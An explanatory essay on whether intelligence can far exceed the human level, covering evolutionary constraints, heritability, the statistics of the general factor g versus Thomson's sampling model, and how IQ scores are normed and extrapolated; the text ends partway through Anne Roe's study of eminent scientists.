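# Can intelligence be raised far above the human level? Evolution, physical limits and the meaning of IQ

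## The question and the concepts it needs

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's results on a set of mental tests with those of other people the same age. The average is 100. If scores follow the bell curve that test makers assume, about two people in three score between 85 and 115, and about one in 30,000 scores above 160. Human brains evolved by natural selection, in which heritable traits become more common when their bearers leave more offspring. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether natural selection has brought human intelligence close to the limit of what is possible. Some think another mind, biological or artificial, could surpass the cleverest human by as much as humans surpass other animals.

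Whether intelligence can be raised far above the human level is at least three questions, though people usually argue about it as one. The first is whether a mind far more capable than any human is possible at all, which depends on physics and the theory of computation. The second is why evolution did not produce such a mind if it is possible, and the answer involves factors such as food, childbirth, mutation and time. The third is whether an IQ score would describe such a mind, which would remain an open question even if the mind existed and could be tested.

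Evolutionary history, physical limits and the meaning of IQ are separate issues, and confusing them produces bad arguments. One such argument is that natural selection would have made people cleverer if it could have, which treats evolutionary history as if it settled what physics allows. Another starts from the correct observation that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, and concludes that talk of such minds is empty. But a flaw in the IQ scale doesn't limit how intelligent something can be. It is also a mistake to assume that an IQ of 300 must refer to something just because the number is as easy to write down as 130.

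Most people who write about the subject presume that intelligence can be raised far above the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out on the website Edge that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a constant of nature. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* adds that no discernible principle would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any person alive. These arguments are weak on their own. There may be a barrier we don't know about, and "more intelligent than any person alive" could mean slightly more or enormously more. Signals have a top speed and computation gives off heat, so the presumption needs figures to support it.

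### Two intuitions about evolution

The argument that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence starts from how useful a brain is. Steven Pinker, in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2010), argues that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", a way of living by causal reasoning and cooperation. Almost everything an animal eats, except fruit, is part of another organism that evolves defences against being eaten, and a creature that can reason about causes can get round those defences within its own lifetime. Brains were therefore useful, they varied heritably, and selection had millions of years to improve them. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares evolution to a surpassingly great engineer, whose products outdo anything people have designed and whose work doctors often fail even to repair. The paper does not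 endorse this comparison, but uses it to look for cases where it fails. If the comparison held, selection should long ago have made any improvement that had no drawbacks, so a better brain would be either impossible or not worth its drawbacks.

The opposing intuition is that selection never worked on intelligence as such. Selection works on fitness, which is the expected contribution of offspring to later generations. A bird that hatches a large brood and loses all of it for lack of food is less fit than one that hatches a few chicks and raises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity, so a fit animal can be unlucky and die childless. Fitness also depends on how much the number of offspring varies, not just on its average. A lineage that leaves two offspring per parent in every generation has four members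 after two generations, while one that alternates between one and three has only three, although both average two.

Natural selection favors cleverness only when it leads to more descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that selection depends only on the number of copies a gene produces, yet it built brains that invented condoms. Pinker's chapter also supports this side, because he holds that abstract thought is a second use of faculties that evolved for the cognitive niche. If so, selection has hardly ever acted on mathematical ability. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's formal mathematics and literacy.

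Bostrom also argues from timing. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*), because humans got there first. A lineage that slowly becomes more intelligent will start a civilization soon after it becomes able to, and a few thousand years of civilization leave natural selection little time to increase its intelligence further. We should therefore expect the first species to build cities to be near the bottom of the range of species that could build them. The argument is good, but it assumes there is such a range, and we know of no other species' civilization to compare with ours.

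Both intuitions rest on unproven assumptions. The pessimist assumes that natural selection has searched thoroughly and has finished. The optimist assumes that greater intelligence often did not lead to more descendants, though it must sometimes have done so, since general learning ability surely kept some people alive. Bostrom and Sandberg introduced the term "evolutionary optimality challenge" in *The Wisdom of Nature* for the question of why humans have not already evolved a given improvement.

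### How selection can stop short

A trade-off occurs when having more of one useful trait means having less of another. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns it uses 60%, according to figures that Bostrom and colleagues cite. When food was scarce, a bigger brain therefore left less energy for everything else. A cleverer human could have been possible and still have had fewer children.

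Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, although a larger change could make it better. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the appendix as a likely example. People might do better without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so each step towards losing it is harmful. If brains have features like this, the lack of something better in nature is only weak evidence that an engineer couldn't build it.

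An allele is one version of a stretch of DNA that varies between people. The sickle-cell allele, for example, protects against malaria when a person has one copy but causes a dangerous anaemia when they have two. An allele reaches fixation when it is the only version left in a population. The alleles that let adults digest milk have been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years but are still far from fixation, since only about 35% of the world's adults can digest milk.

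That pace is not unusual. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies. At 25 years a generation, that takes 230,000 years, which is most of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, and fixation takes longer still. Evolution can therefore do less in millions of years than one might expect, although mutations can spread faster in small populations.

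### What heritability does and does not measure

Selection can only act on differences that parents pass on. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that goes with genetic differences. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a heritability of 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. This calculation assumes that both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same degree.

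It also assumes that the effects of genes add up. An additive effect is the change in a trait from swapping one allele, assuming the change is the same whatever the other alleles are. For example, if one copy of an allele adds half a centimetre to height, a second copy adds another half. But real alleles can show dominance, where the first copy might add a whole centimetre and the second nothing.

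A polygenic score is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the estimated effects of many alleles. For each allele one multiplies the estimated effect, β, by the number of copies that the person carries, *x*:

score = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + …

Someone with two copies of an allele worth +0.3 cm and one copy of an allele worth −0.1 cm scores +0.5 cm from those two alleles. Geneticists need such sums because single alleles have such small effects. According to the encyclopedia, twin studies put the heritability of cognitive ability at roughly 50%, while a single variant typically accounts for less than 0.04% of the variation.

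Heritability does not set a ceiling on a trait. Height has a heritability of about 0.8, yet people in many countries grew markedly taller over the twentieth century as food and medicine improved. If everybody carried the same alleles, heritability would be zero because there would be no genetic differences, but genes would still build brains as before. Heritability describes only the variation that exists in one population, so it does not reflect the effects of alleles that nobody carries.

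Heritability predicts how quickly a population responds to selection. With an additive heritability of 0.5, parents who average 10 units above the mean will have children who average about 5 units above it. Heritability does not predict how many generations a trait can keep responding.

The biologist Richard Lewontin criticized heritability even as a description of variation. He argued in 1974 that genes and environments interact too much for anyone to divide the variation cleanly between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a near consensus among philosophers of biology in his favor, with a few outspoken dissenters. The dispute is about what causes the differences between people, so Lewontin's objection doesn't support the idea of a ceiling on intelligence. If he is right, heritability is an even poorer guide to what genes could do in new combinations or new surroundings.

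### From a raw score to an IQ

A raw score is just the number of points somebody got. The school psychologist Joseph Glutting, in *Glutting's Guide for Norm-Referenced Test Score Interpretation, Using a Sample Psychological Report*, warns that raw scores have no meaning by themselves and do not come in equal units, so that ten more points on an easy stretch of a test need not reflect the same gain as ten on a hard one. The meaning comes from the norming sample, the people whose results fix what each raw score is worth in IQ points. Modern tests report a deviation IQ, which places a person in a reference group of the same age, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15:

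IQ = 100 + 15*z*, where *z* = (raw score − group mean) ÷ group SD

So *z* is the number of SDs by which the person stands above or below the average. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Intellectual Development of Children as Measured by the Wechsler Intelligence Scale* (1971) has real numbers to put in. Between 1963 and 1965 its survey examined 7,119 American children aged 6 to 11, who took, among other things, a vocabulary test worth up to 80 points. Ten-year-olds averaged 31.6 points with an SD of 9.0. A ten-year-old with 40 points therefore has *z* = (40 − 31.6) ÷ 9.0 = 0.93, and an IQ of 114. (One vocabulary test is too little for a proper IQ. A full test pools ten or so subtests, whose scores all tend to rise and fall together, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*.)

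A six-year-old who scored the same 40 points would have an IQ of 164, since six-year-olds averaged 16.4 with an SD of 5.57, which gives a *z* of 4.24. The IQ differs only because the comparison group has changed. Conversely, an average child's score nearly doubles, from 16.4 points at six to 31.6 at ten, while their IQ stays at 100.

The formula also gives an IQ for scores that nobody got. The best vocabulary result in the survey, by an eleven-year-old, was 16 points short of the maximum, which corresponds to an IQ of 145 for that age. A perfect score would correspond to 170. No child in the sample performed at that level, so the figure comes from extending a straight line past the last data point. Assigning an IQ to a mind beyond all humans would require extending the line much further.

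### What "far above" can mean

In the most modest sense of the phrase, a mind is "far above the human level" if it matches the best human at every task. It would play chess like a world champion, prove theorems like a leading mathematician and negotiate like a seasoned diplomat. No person has come close to that combination, although some human has already performed at that level in each task separately. I. J. Good's definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" is stricter because it requires the machine to far surpass any person in all intellectual activities.

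In another sense, a superhuman intelligence thinks as humans do but does much more of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, separates a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human does but faster, from a "collective" one, which consists of many smaller intellects working together. A human-like mind running a thousand times faster would get through a year of thought in under nine hours. Adding copies helps less reliably, because the work must be divisible into parts. In the guide's example, ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a bit sooner than one person does, whereas one person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time.

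In the most demanding sense, intelligence far above the human level means thinking that no human could follow. Bostrom calls this "quality" superintelligence and explains it by analogy with the difference between people and other animals. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It is hard to define the idea without relying on the notion of quality, as this definition does. Some people suspect that quality is only speed, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation step by step. But that person might not understand the computation. Given more than a lifetime, a clerk could work through a chess program by hand and arrive at an excellent move without knowing why it was good.

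Evolution's record is more relevant to some of these senses than to others. Bostrom and colleagues point out that evolution could probably never have produced high-performance silicon chips, even if they would have helped an animal. A brain also can't make a working copy of itself with all its memories. The absence of very fast or freely copied minds in nature is therefore almost no evidence that they are impossible. But the pessimist's argument from millions of years of evolution has some force against minds of higher quality, because selection could rearrange neurons, and did.

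## 1904 to 2022: how the general factor was found and what may cause it

Combining about ten subtests into one IQ makes sense only if the subtests have something in common. Psychologists call this common element the general factor, *g*, and have argued since 1904 about what produces it. The answer matters for minds above the human level, because people who speak of "more intelligence" usually picture one thing that a mind can have more of. That picture may be right if differences in IQ come mainly from one property of the brain, such as the speed of its signals, but it is wrong if *g* is an average over hundreds of unrelated abilities.

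### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman compared how well children did at school with how well they could tell apart two nearly identical musical tones, shades or weights. Earlier psychologists had looked for such a connection and mostly found little.

At one preparatory school Spearman had the boys' examination results in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, a ranking of their musical talent, and his own measurements of their sense of pitch. He worked out the correlation between every two of these. A correlation of 0 means that two rankings have nothing to do with each other, and a correlation of 1 means that they match perfectly. All fifteen came out positive:

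| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Spearman was struck by how orderly the figures were. Suppose that classics depends on a common factor with strength *a*, mathematics with strength *b* and music with strength *c*, and that the three share nothing else. Classics then correlates with music at *ac* and mathematics correlates with music at *bc*, so their ratio is *a*/*b*. Replacing music with another subject changes *c* but not the ratio. In the table, the correlation for classics is 1.24 times that for mathematics with French, 1.22 times with English and 1.24 times with music, but 1.47 times with pitch. The match is imperfect but close for a single class of boys.

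Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, so Spearman devised a correction. He divided the correlation between two things by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations between separate measurements of each thing. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which correctly implied that both had aimed at the same bands.

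He then treated pitch and music as two measures of one ability, and the four school subjects as four measures of another. The two groups correlated with each other at 0.56 on average, while the correlations within them were 0.40 and 0.71. The formula gives a correlation between the two abilities of a little over 1. A second method gave 0.96, and Spearman took the true figure to be 1. The ability behind pitch and music was apparently the same as the one behind the school subjects.

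Spearman inferred that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Most of his later opponents could have accepted "group of Functions". He declined to say what the function was, and he admitted that the law needed far more evidence. His main correlation between pitch and schoolwork came from 22 boys. His data also contained an exception to the law. When he compared two exercises in Latin with two in French, the formula gave 0.86, so each language involved something that the other did not.

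### One factor or several

More exceptions of that kind appeared as samples grew. People's scores in vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than a single common factor can explain, and so do their scores in mental rotation and spatial navigation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model without *g*. In his model, people have several unrelated "primary mental abilities", each of which affects their scores on its own group of tests.

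*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) recounts that people who were strong in one of Thurstone's separate abilities tended to be strong in the rest, and psychologists needed a general factor again to account for that. Most of them settled on a hierarchy, with individual tests at the bottom, group factors such as verbal and spatial ability above them, and *g* at the top, summarizing the correlations among the group factors. In large and varied sets of tests, *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the total variation in scores.

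The hierarchy describes the data well, but a good fit does not show that *g* is real. A model that removes *g* and lets the group factors correlate freely fits at least as well. Defenders of *g* correctly reply that this second model leaves the correlations between the group factors unexplained, but adding *g* explains them only if *g* stands for something real in people's minds or brains.

### How four scores become one

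A small example shows what the statistics can do. Take four tests, every two of which correlate at 0.5, and rescale each so that its variance (the square of the SD) is 1. The total variance is then 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this as possible, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum consists of four variances of 1 and twelve covariances of 0.5, because each of the six pairs counts twice:

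¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

Mathematicians call this number the component's eigenvalue. When all the correlations are equal, it is the sum of one row of the correlation table, 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. This one component therefore captures 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of the variance in the four tests, and the other three capture 12.5% each.

A principal component differs slightly from a factor. Factor analysis, which psychologists normally use, models only the correlations between tests and leaves out whatever is peculiar to each test. In this example it gives each test a loading of 0.71 on the common factor, because 0.71 × 0.71 gives the correlation of 0.5 between tests, and the factor accounts for half the variance. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who went into genetics, explains *g* geometrically in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). If one plots each person as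 a point, with one axis for each test, the points form a stretched cloud, and *g* is a person's position along its length. Hsu adds that the exact direction depends on the choice of tests, and that the various versions of *g* in use correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8.

The same arithmetic can produce a general factor from data that have nothing to do with minds. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), applied this kind of analysis to ten attributes of various car models and got a leading component that amounted to the size of the car. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, there must mathematically be a leading factor to which every test contributes positively. That factor can also be large by chance. When Shalizi had a computer fill tables for five imaginary tests with random positive correlations, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on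 average. The size of *g* therefore cannot show that it has a single cause.

### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had seen the difficulty long before. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) starts from a known experiment with dice. Someone throws a handful of dice and notes the total, then rethrows half of them and notes the new total of all the dice. Over many repetitions the two totals correlate at one-half, because half of the dice count towards both.

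In place of dice, imagine that the brain has 1,000 small processes, which vary from person to person by equal amounts and independently of one another. Each mental test draws at random on half of them. Two tests then use 500 processes each, and a process in the first test has an even chance of being in the second, so they share about 250. Only the shared processes make the scores vary together, and the expected correlation is

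250 ÷ √(500 × 500) = 0.5

In general, if two tests draw on fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a pool of *N* processes, the same step gives a correlation of *p*₁*p*₂*N* ÷ √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

Four such tests produce the same correlations as the worked example, and their first component accounts for the same 62.5% of the variance. Yet nobody in this imaginary population has a general ability. A person who does well on all four tests is above average on many processes, but another high scorer may be above average on quite different ones.

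For his own demonstration, Thomson designed ten "tests" himself instead of relying on random draws. The tests depended on 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards between two and five. No die counted towards more than five tests, so nothing in the arrangement resembled a general factor. He and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and he applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor. A value of 1 was supposed to prove that there was one. The result was 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to tell his arrangement apart from one with a real general factor.

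Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since he had argued only that Spearman's mathematics could not show it to be a fact. Gavan Tredoux's *A Gaggle of g's* (2025) traces how Thomson later came to believe in his own alternative, although he conceded in an obituary of Spearman that there probably was a general factor.

Some of the evidence fits Thomson's account poorly. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), list objections by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests are good measures of *g*, although they ought to draw on few processes. Repeating a string of digits forwards and repeating it backwards look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the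 others, which is hard to explain if every test draws on processes from all over the brain.

Tredoux objects that processes which can help with any test are already small pieces of general ability, so Thomson has assumed what he set out to explain. This uses "general" too broadly, because a thousand independent processes differ from a single ability in that nothing has to raise them all at once. Tredoux is more persuasive about hard problems. Solving one takes many steps in the right order, which a mind cannot manage just by using more processes. Something has to divide up the task and combine the partial results, and Thomson's model includes nothing that does this.

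### Is *g* a myth?

Shalizi revived Thomson's argument with a computer simulation of 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities. He gave them 11 tests, the number in an earlier edition of a widely used IQ test for adults. Each test drew on hundreds of abilities, and only three abilities featured in all 11. In the first run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance in the scores, and a standard statistical check found no sign that more than one factor was needed. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29%, but still within the range for real IQ tests.

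He also shows that heritability does not prove *g* is real, as a common argument from genetics claims. Height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, though it means nothing.

The essay's title overstates its argument. Shalizi grants that a single cause may exist after all, and compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of it. He also admits that Thomson's model works too well, because one factor is enough to describe its simulated scores, whereas scores on real IQ tests always require several.

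Shalizi's essay annoyed many people who work with IQ. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a pseudonymous blog post of 2013, argues that he got key facts wrong and left out the best evidence on the other side. Hsu recommended the post on his blog, in *Myths, Sisyphus and g*, as a well-written refutation. Shalizi is open to attack where he claims that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. That can't be the whole explanation, because Thurstone had good reason to want abilities that did not correlate, and he couldn't keep them from correlating. Kovacs and Conway count hundreds of studies in which tests correlate positively, and call this perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. The pattern is not quite universal, since *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, points out that correlations among single test items are often low, zero or negative.

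The correlations are real, but they don't establish that there is one cause, because they fit both Spearman's single factor and Thomson's many separate abilities. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) fits an updated version of Thomson's model to test scores and concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different workings of the brain. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, last updated in 2025, Shalizi suggests looking at something other than correlations. He points out that if one factor lies behind all the tests, people's scores without measurement error must fall along a straight line through the space of possible scores, whereas thousands of separate abilities would impose no such restriction. He leaves it to others to find out whether real data are good enough to show the difference.

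### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues offered an explanation, called mutualism, in which the correlations are neither a sign of one cause nor a by-product of overlapping tests. They borrowed it from ecology. In a healthy lake the fish, plants and water quality may all be good together because each helps the others, and nobody would look for a single "lake factor". Likewise, a better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make more of the memory. Each mental process *x* grows according to

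d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *a* is the speed of growth, *K* is the level that the process would reach unaided, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much process *j* helps process *i*. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so every process ends up at its own level plus a contribution from all the others.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. The unaided levels were independent of one another and averaged 3, and every *M* was 0.05. Solving the equation for these values gives

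*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 *K*s) ÷ 1.05

The sum is the same for all of one person's processes, so they correlate at about 0.51. The simulation matched this result, and a single factor fitted the scores well. When the researchers made processes help each other more within four groups than between them, the scores formed a hierarchy like the one psychologists find in real tests.

Mutualism also explains why tests in the first three years of life barely predict a person's scores at 18, while tests at age 11 predict them quite well. In the model, the processes start out uncorrelated and become correlated only as they develop, and their starting levels don't affect their final levels. A fixed property of the brain that was present from birth should show up earlier, though tests for infants may fail to measure it.

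### Bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway stay closer to Thomson. In their process overlap theory, tests share some of the processes they require, but the overlap is not random. Nearly every test requires executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, controlling attention and holding information in working memory. Verbal or spatial processes are used only when the content requires them. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, the shared executive processes make all tests correlate, and the more specialized ones make similar tests cluster together.

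The executive processes act as a bottleneck, because strength elsewhere can't make up for a failure of attention. In a simplified example, someone who manages the attention part of a vocabulary question 60% of the time and the verbal part 95% of the time succeeds on 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of questions. A perfect vocabulary would raise that only to 60%, but perfect attention would raise it to 95%.

Kovacs and Conway argue that *g* describes differences between people, not something inside one person. They say the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. They also cite patients whose brain damage impaired their spatial ability but not their verbal ability, or the reverse. If both abilities rested on one general ability, losing one and keeping the other should be impossible. Jensen and Eysenck brought similar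 evidence against Thomson, which shows how little of the evidence favors only one side. A supporter of *g* can also answer that the damage affected a group factor and not *g*.

Jensen, the leading defender of *g* in the late twentieth century, thought it reflected a property that all mental processes share, above all their speed. He agreed that *g* was not itself a mental process. Nobody has found a property that adequately explains *g*. Kovacs and Conway single out one promising candidate, the condition of the brain's white matter, the long fibers that connect distant regions, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in *g*.

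The disagreement is over whether an IQ is more like a temperature or a cost-of-living index. A temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it, while a cost-of-living index exists only as a summary of prices, though it can be extremely useful. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) uses "reflective" for a cause of test scores and "formative" for a consequence of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) hold that IQ is formative. *Getting Spearman Off the Skyhook* (2016), a reply to their theory, suggests that both descriptions could be right, because *g* may be a composite at the level of the brain and still work as a single trait in psychology.

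### What the scores predict

IQ can predict outcomes even if it has no single cause. Hsu reports that when people take a cognitive test twice, even a year apart, their two scores correlate at 0.9 to 0.95, and that scores correlate with university performance at about 0.4. Conway and his co-authors report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that *g* also predicts income, health and length of life.

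The best-known estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance, about 0.5, was probably too high. Employers tend to hire people with good scores, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which makes the correlation look weaker among employees. Researchers had raised their estimates to correct for this. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-analysed the evidence, argued that many of the corrections had been too large, and lowered the estimate to about 0.3. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the revision reduces that share from about 25% to about 9%. Test scores are still useful to employers, but most of the variation in job performance comes from factors the tests don't measure.

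Predictions of this kind do not show what *g* is. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ with physical fitness and good looks. This score would probably predict success in life better than IQ does, but nobody would think it measured a single property of the body.

### What there would be to increase

If a single property caused *g*, making a mind more intelligent could be simple in principle. An engineer who found that property could increase it until it reached a physical limit, and every ability would improve together.

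If Thomson was right, *g* rises only when the parts do, but a small rise in each part would produce a large rise in the total. In the example above, a test score is the sum of 500 independent processes. If each has an SD of 1, the sum has an SD of √500, or about 22. Raising every process by half an SD, to a level that about three people in ten already exceed on any one of them, would raise the sum by 250, which is more than 11 SDs. Nobody has ever been that far above average, because nobody is lucky in all 500 processes at once. The calculation assumes that the contributions would still add up at that level, and Tredoux's point about coordination is a good reason to doubt that they would.

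Process overlap theory implies that improving attention and working memory would help with almost everything, until some other process became the bottleneck. Mutualism implies, more strangely, that a small increase in how much mental processes help one another could raise their average level greatly. With the values that van der Maas and colleagues used, including a mutual help *M* of 0.05, the average process ends up at 12, four times the level it would reach unaided. Raising *M* to 0.06 increases the average to 30. At about 0.067 growth never stops, which the researchers rightly dismiss as unrealistic. In their basic model *M* is the same for everybody, so it contributes nothing to the differences between people, and a psychologist who studied only those differences could miss the quantity that mattered most.

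## 1912 to 2025: what a score means outside the group it was normed on

Most of the very high childhood IQs that people still quote come from a formula that predates the deviation IQ and gave the same children much higher scores.

### Mental age

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age. Mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score. Lewis Terman, who adapted a French test for American schools, multiplied the quotient by 100:

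ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ real age

A six-year-old who does as well as the average nine-year-old has a ratio IQ of 150, and one who does as well as the average twelve-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200. In 1921 Terman began following a group of gifted Californian children into adulthood. Their IQs ranged from 135 to 200, according to *A Journey into Chaos*, an article on creativity and the brain.

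A ratio IQ of 200 is much more common than a deviation IQ of 200 would be. In the American vocabulary survey of the 1960s, a six-year-old who matched the ten-year-olds' average of 31.6 points had a mental age of ten and a ratio IQ of 167. The same child scored 2.73 SDs above the average six-year-old, for a deviation IQ of 141. If scores follow a bell curve, about one child in 315 does that well, whereas only one in 250,000 has a deviation IQ of 167.

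The ratio measures reasonably well how many years ahead a child is, but a year of mental growth means less at twelve than at four. The spread of ratio IQs also differed from age to age, so a child could keep the same rank among classmates and still gain or lose points. The formula fails for adults because scores on most tests stop rising around the end of the teens. A 40-year-old who did as well as the average 20-year-old would get an IQ of 50. Testers avoided this by treating every adult as about sixteen. David Wechsler dropped the quotient in his adult test of 1939 and compared people with others of their own age. Terman's test did the same in 1960.

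People kept using the old numbers after the formula was dropped. Lubinski (2009) describes the top 1% as running from an IQ of about 137 to beyond 200. With an SD of 15, the top 1% begins at 135. The figure of 137 fits an SD of 16, which Terman's test used for decades. On the deviation scale, nobody has an IQ beyond 200.

### How rare a high score is

If IQs follow a normal curve exactly, each score has a definite rarity:

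| Deviation IQ | SDs above the mean | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.33 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

The higher the IQ score, the more each additional 15 points increases its rarity. People above 160 are 43 times rarer than people above 145, and people above 190 are about 290 times rarer than people above 175.

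The highest-ranked person among 8 billion would be 6.33 SDs above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 195. The chance that anybody alive is above 200 is about one in ten. Even among the roughly 117 billion people who have ever been born, the top person would score about 201, so nobody has ever had a deviation IQ of 250.

These rarities come from the normal curve that test makers use, by convention, to convert ranks into IQs. A score of 160 means "one in 32,000", even if the cleverest person in 32,000 is only slightly cleverer than the runner-up. The convention also affects claims that sound like discoveries. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, a review of fifty years of research on gifted children, state that the top 1% contains over a third of the whole range of ability. On a normal curve, that share depends on how many people are included. For 8 billion people,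 scores run from 5 to 195 and the top 1% takes up 60 of those 190 points, so the claim is nearly right. In a sample of 1,200, the expected range is only 53 to 147, and the top 1% takes up about an eighth of it.

### Ceilings and small samples

No norming sample comes near 8 billion. The fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test, published in 2008, was normed on 2,200 Americans in thirteen age bands, most of which had 200 people. The highest scorer among 200 people typically has an IQ of about 139. Test publishers can use data from neighbouring age bands to improve their estimates somewhat, but they would have to test about 316,000 people in a single band to find ten above 160. The scores at the top of the tables are therefore mostly extrapolated.

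Tests also run out of hard questions. If a subtest has 40 questions, it cannot distinguish two people who both get 40 right, even if one of them found it easy. Careless slips then matter a great deal, because one missed question near the top can cost several IQ points. Given the correlation of 0.9 to 0.95 between two sittings, one can work out the typical error in a score, which is the SD multiplied by the square root of 1 minus the correlation:

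15 × √(1 − 0.95) = 3.4 points, or 4.7 points if the correlation is 0.9

That is an average over all test-takers, and the error is commonly two to four times larger for very high scores than for scores near the mean. A measured 150 could easily belong to somebody whose average over many sittings would be 140. It could also belong to somebody whose average would be 160, but that is less likely because there are many more people at 140 than at 160.

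Online surveys give a crude illustration. *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* examines data in which the IQs people reported from earlier tests correlated with their scores on a new test at 0.6 when the reported IQ was below 140, but at −0.02 when it was above 140. Boasting and bad memory must explain some of this, and correlations shrink within a narrow range of scores. Still, in this data, a reported difference between 145 and 160 did not help predict who would do better on the new test.

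### Anne Roe's scientists

The psychologist Anne Roe (1952) tried to get past the ceiling by writing a harder test. She spent five years studying 64 of the most eminent scientists in the United States, all men, whom panels of experts in each field had chosen. Ordinary IQ tests would have been too easy for them. So she obtained difficult verbal, spatial and mathematical questions from the company that administers the SAT, the American college admission test, and made three timed tests out of them. The results, after conversion to IQs, look astonishing:

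| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical | 128 | 154 | 194 |

The verbal median of 166, which people still cite as evidence that great scientists have IQs far above 150, comes from tests that nobody had taken before. Roe admitted that at first she had no idea how anyone else would do on them. To get norms, she used a group of doctoral students at a teachers' college who took both her questions and standard IQ tests.

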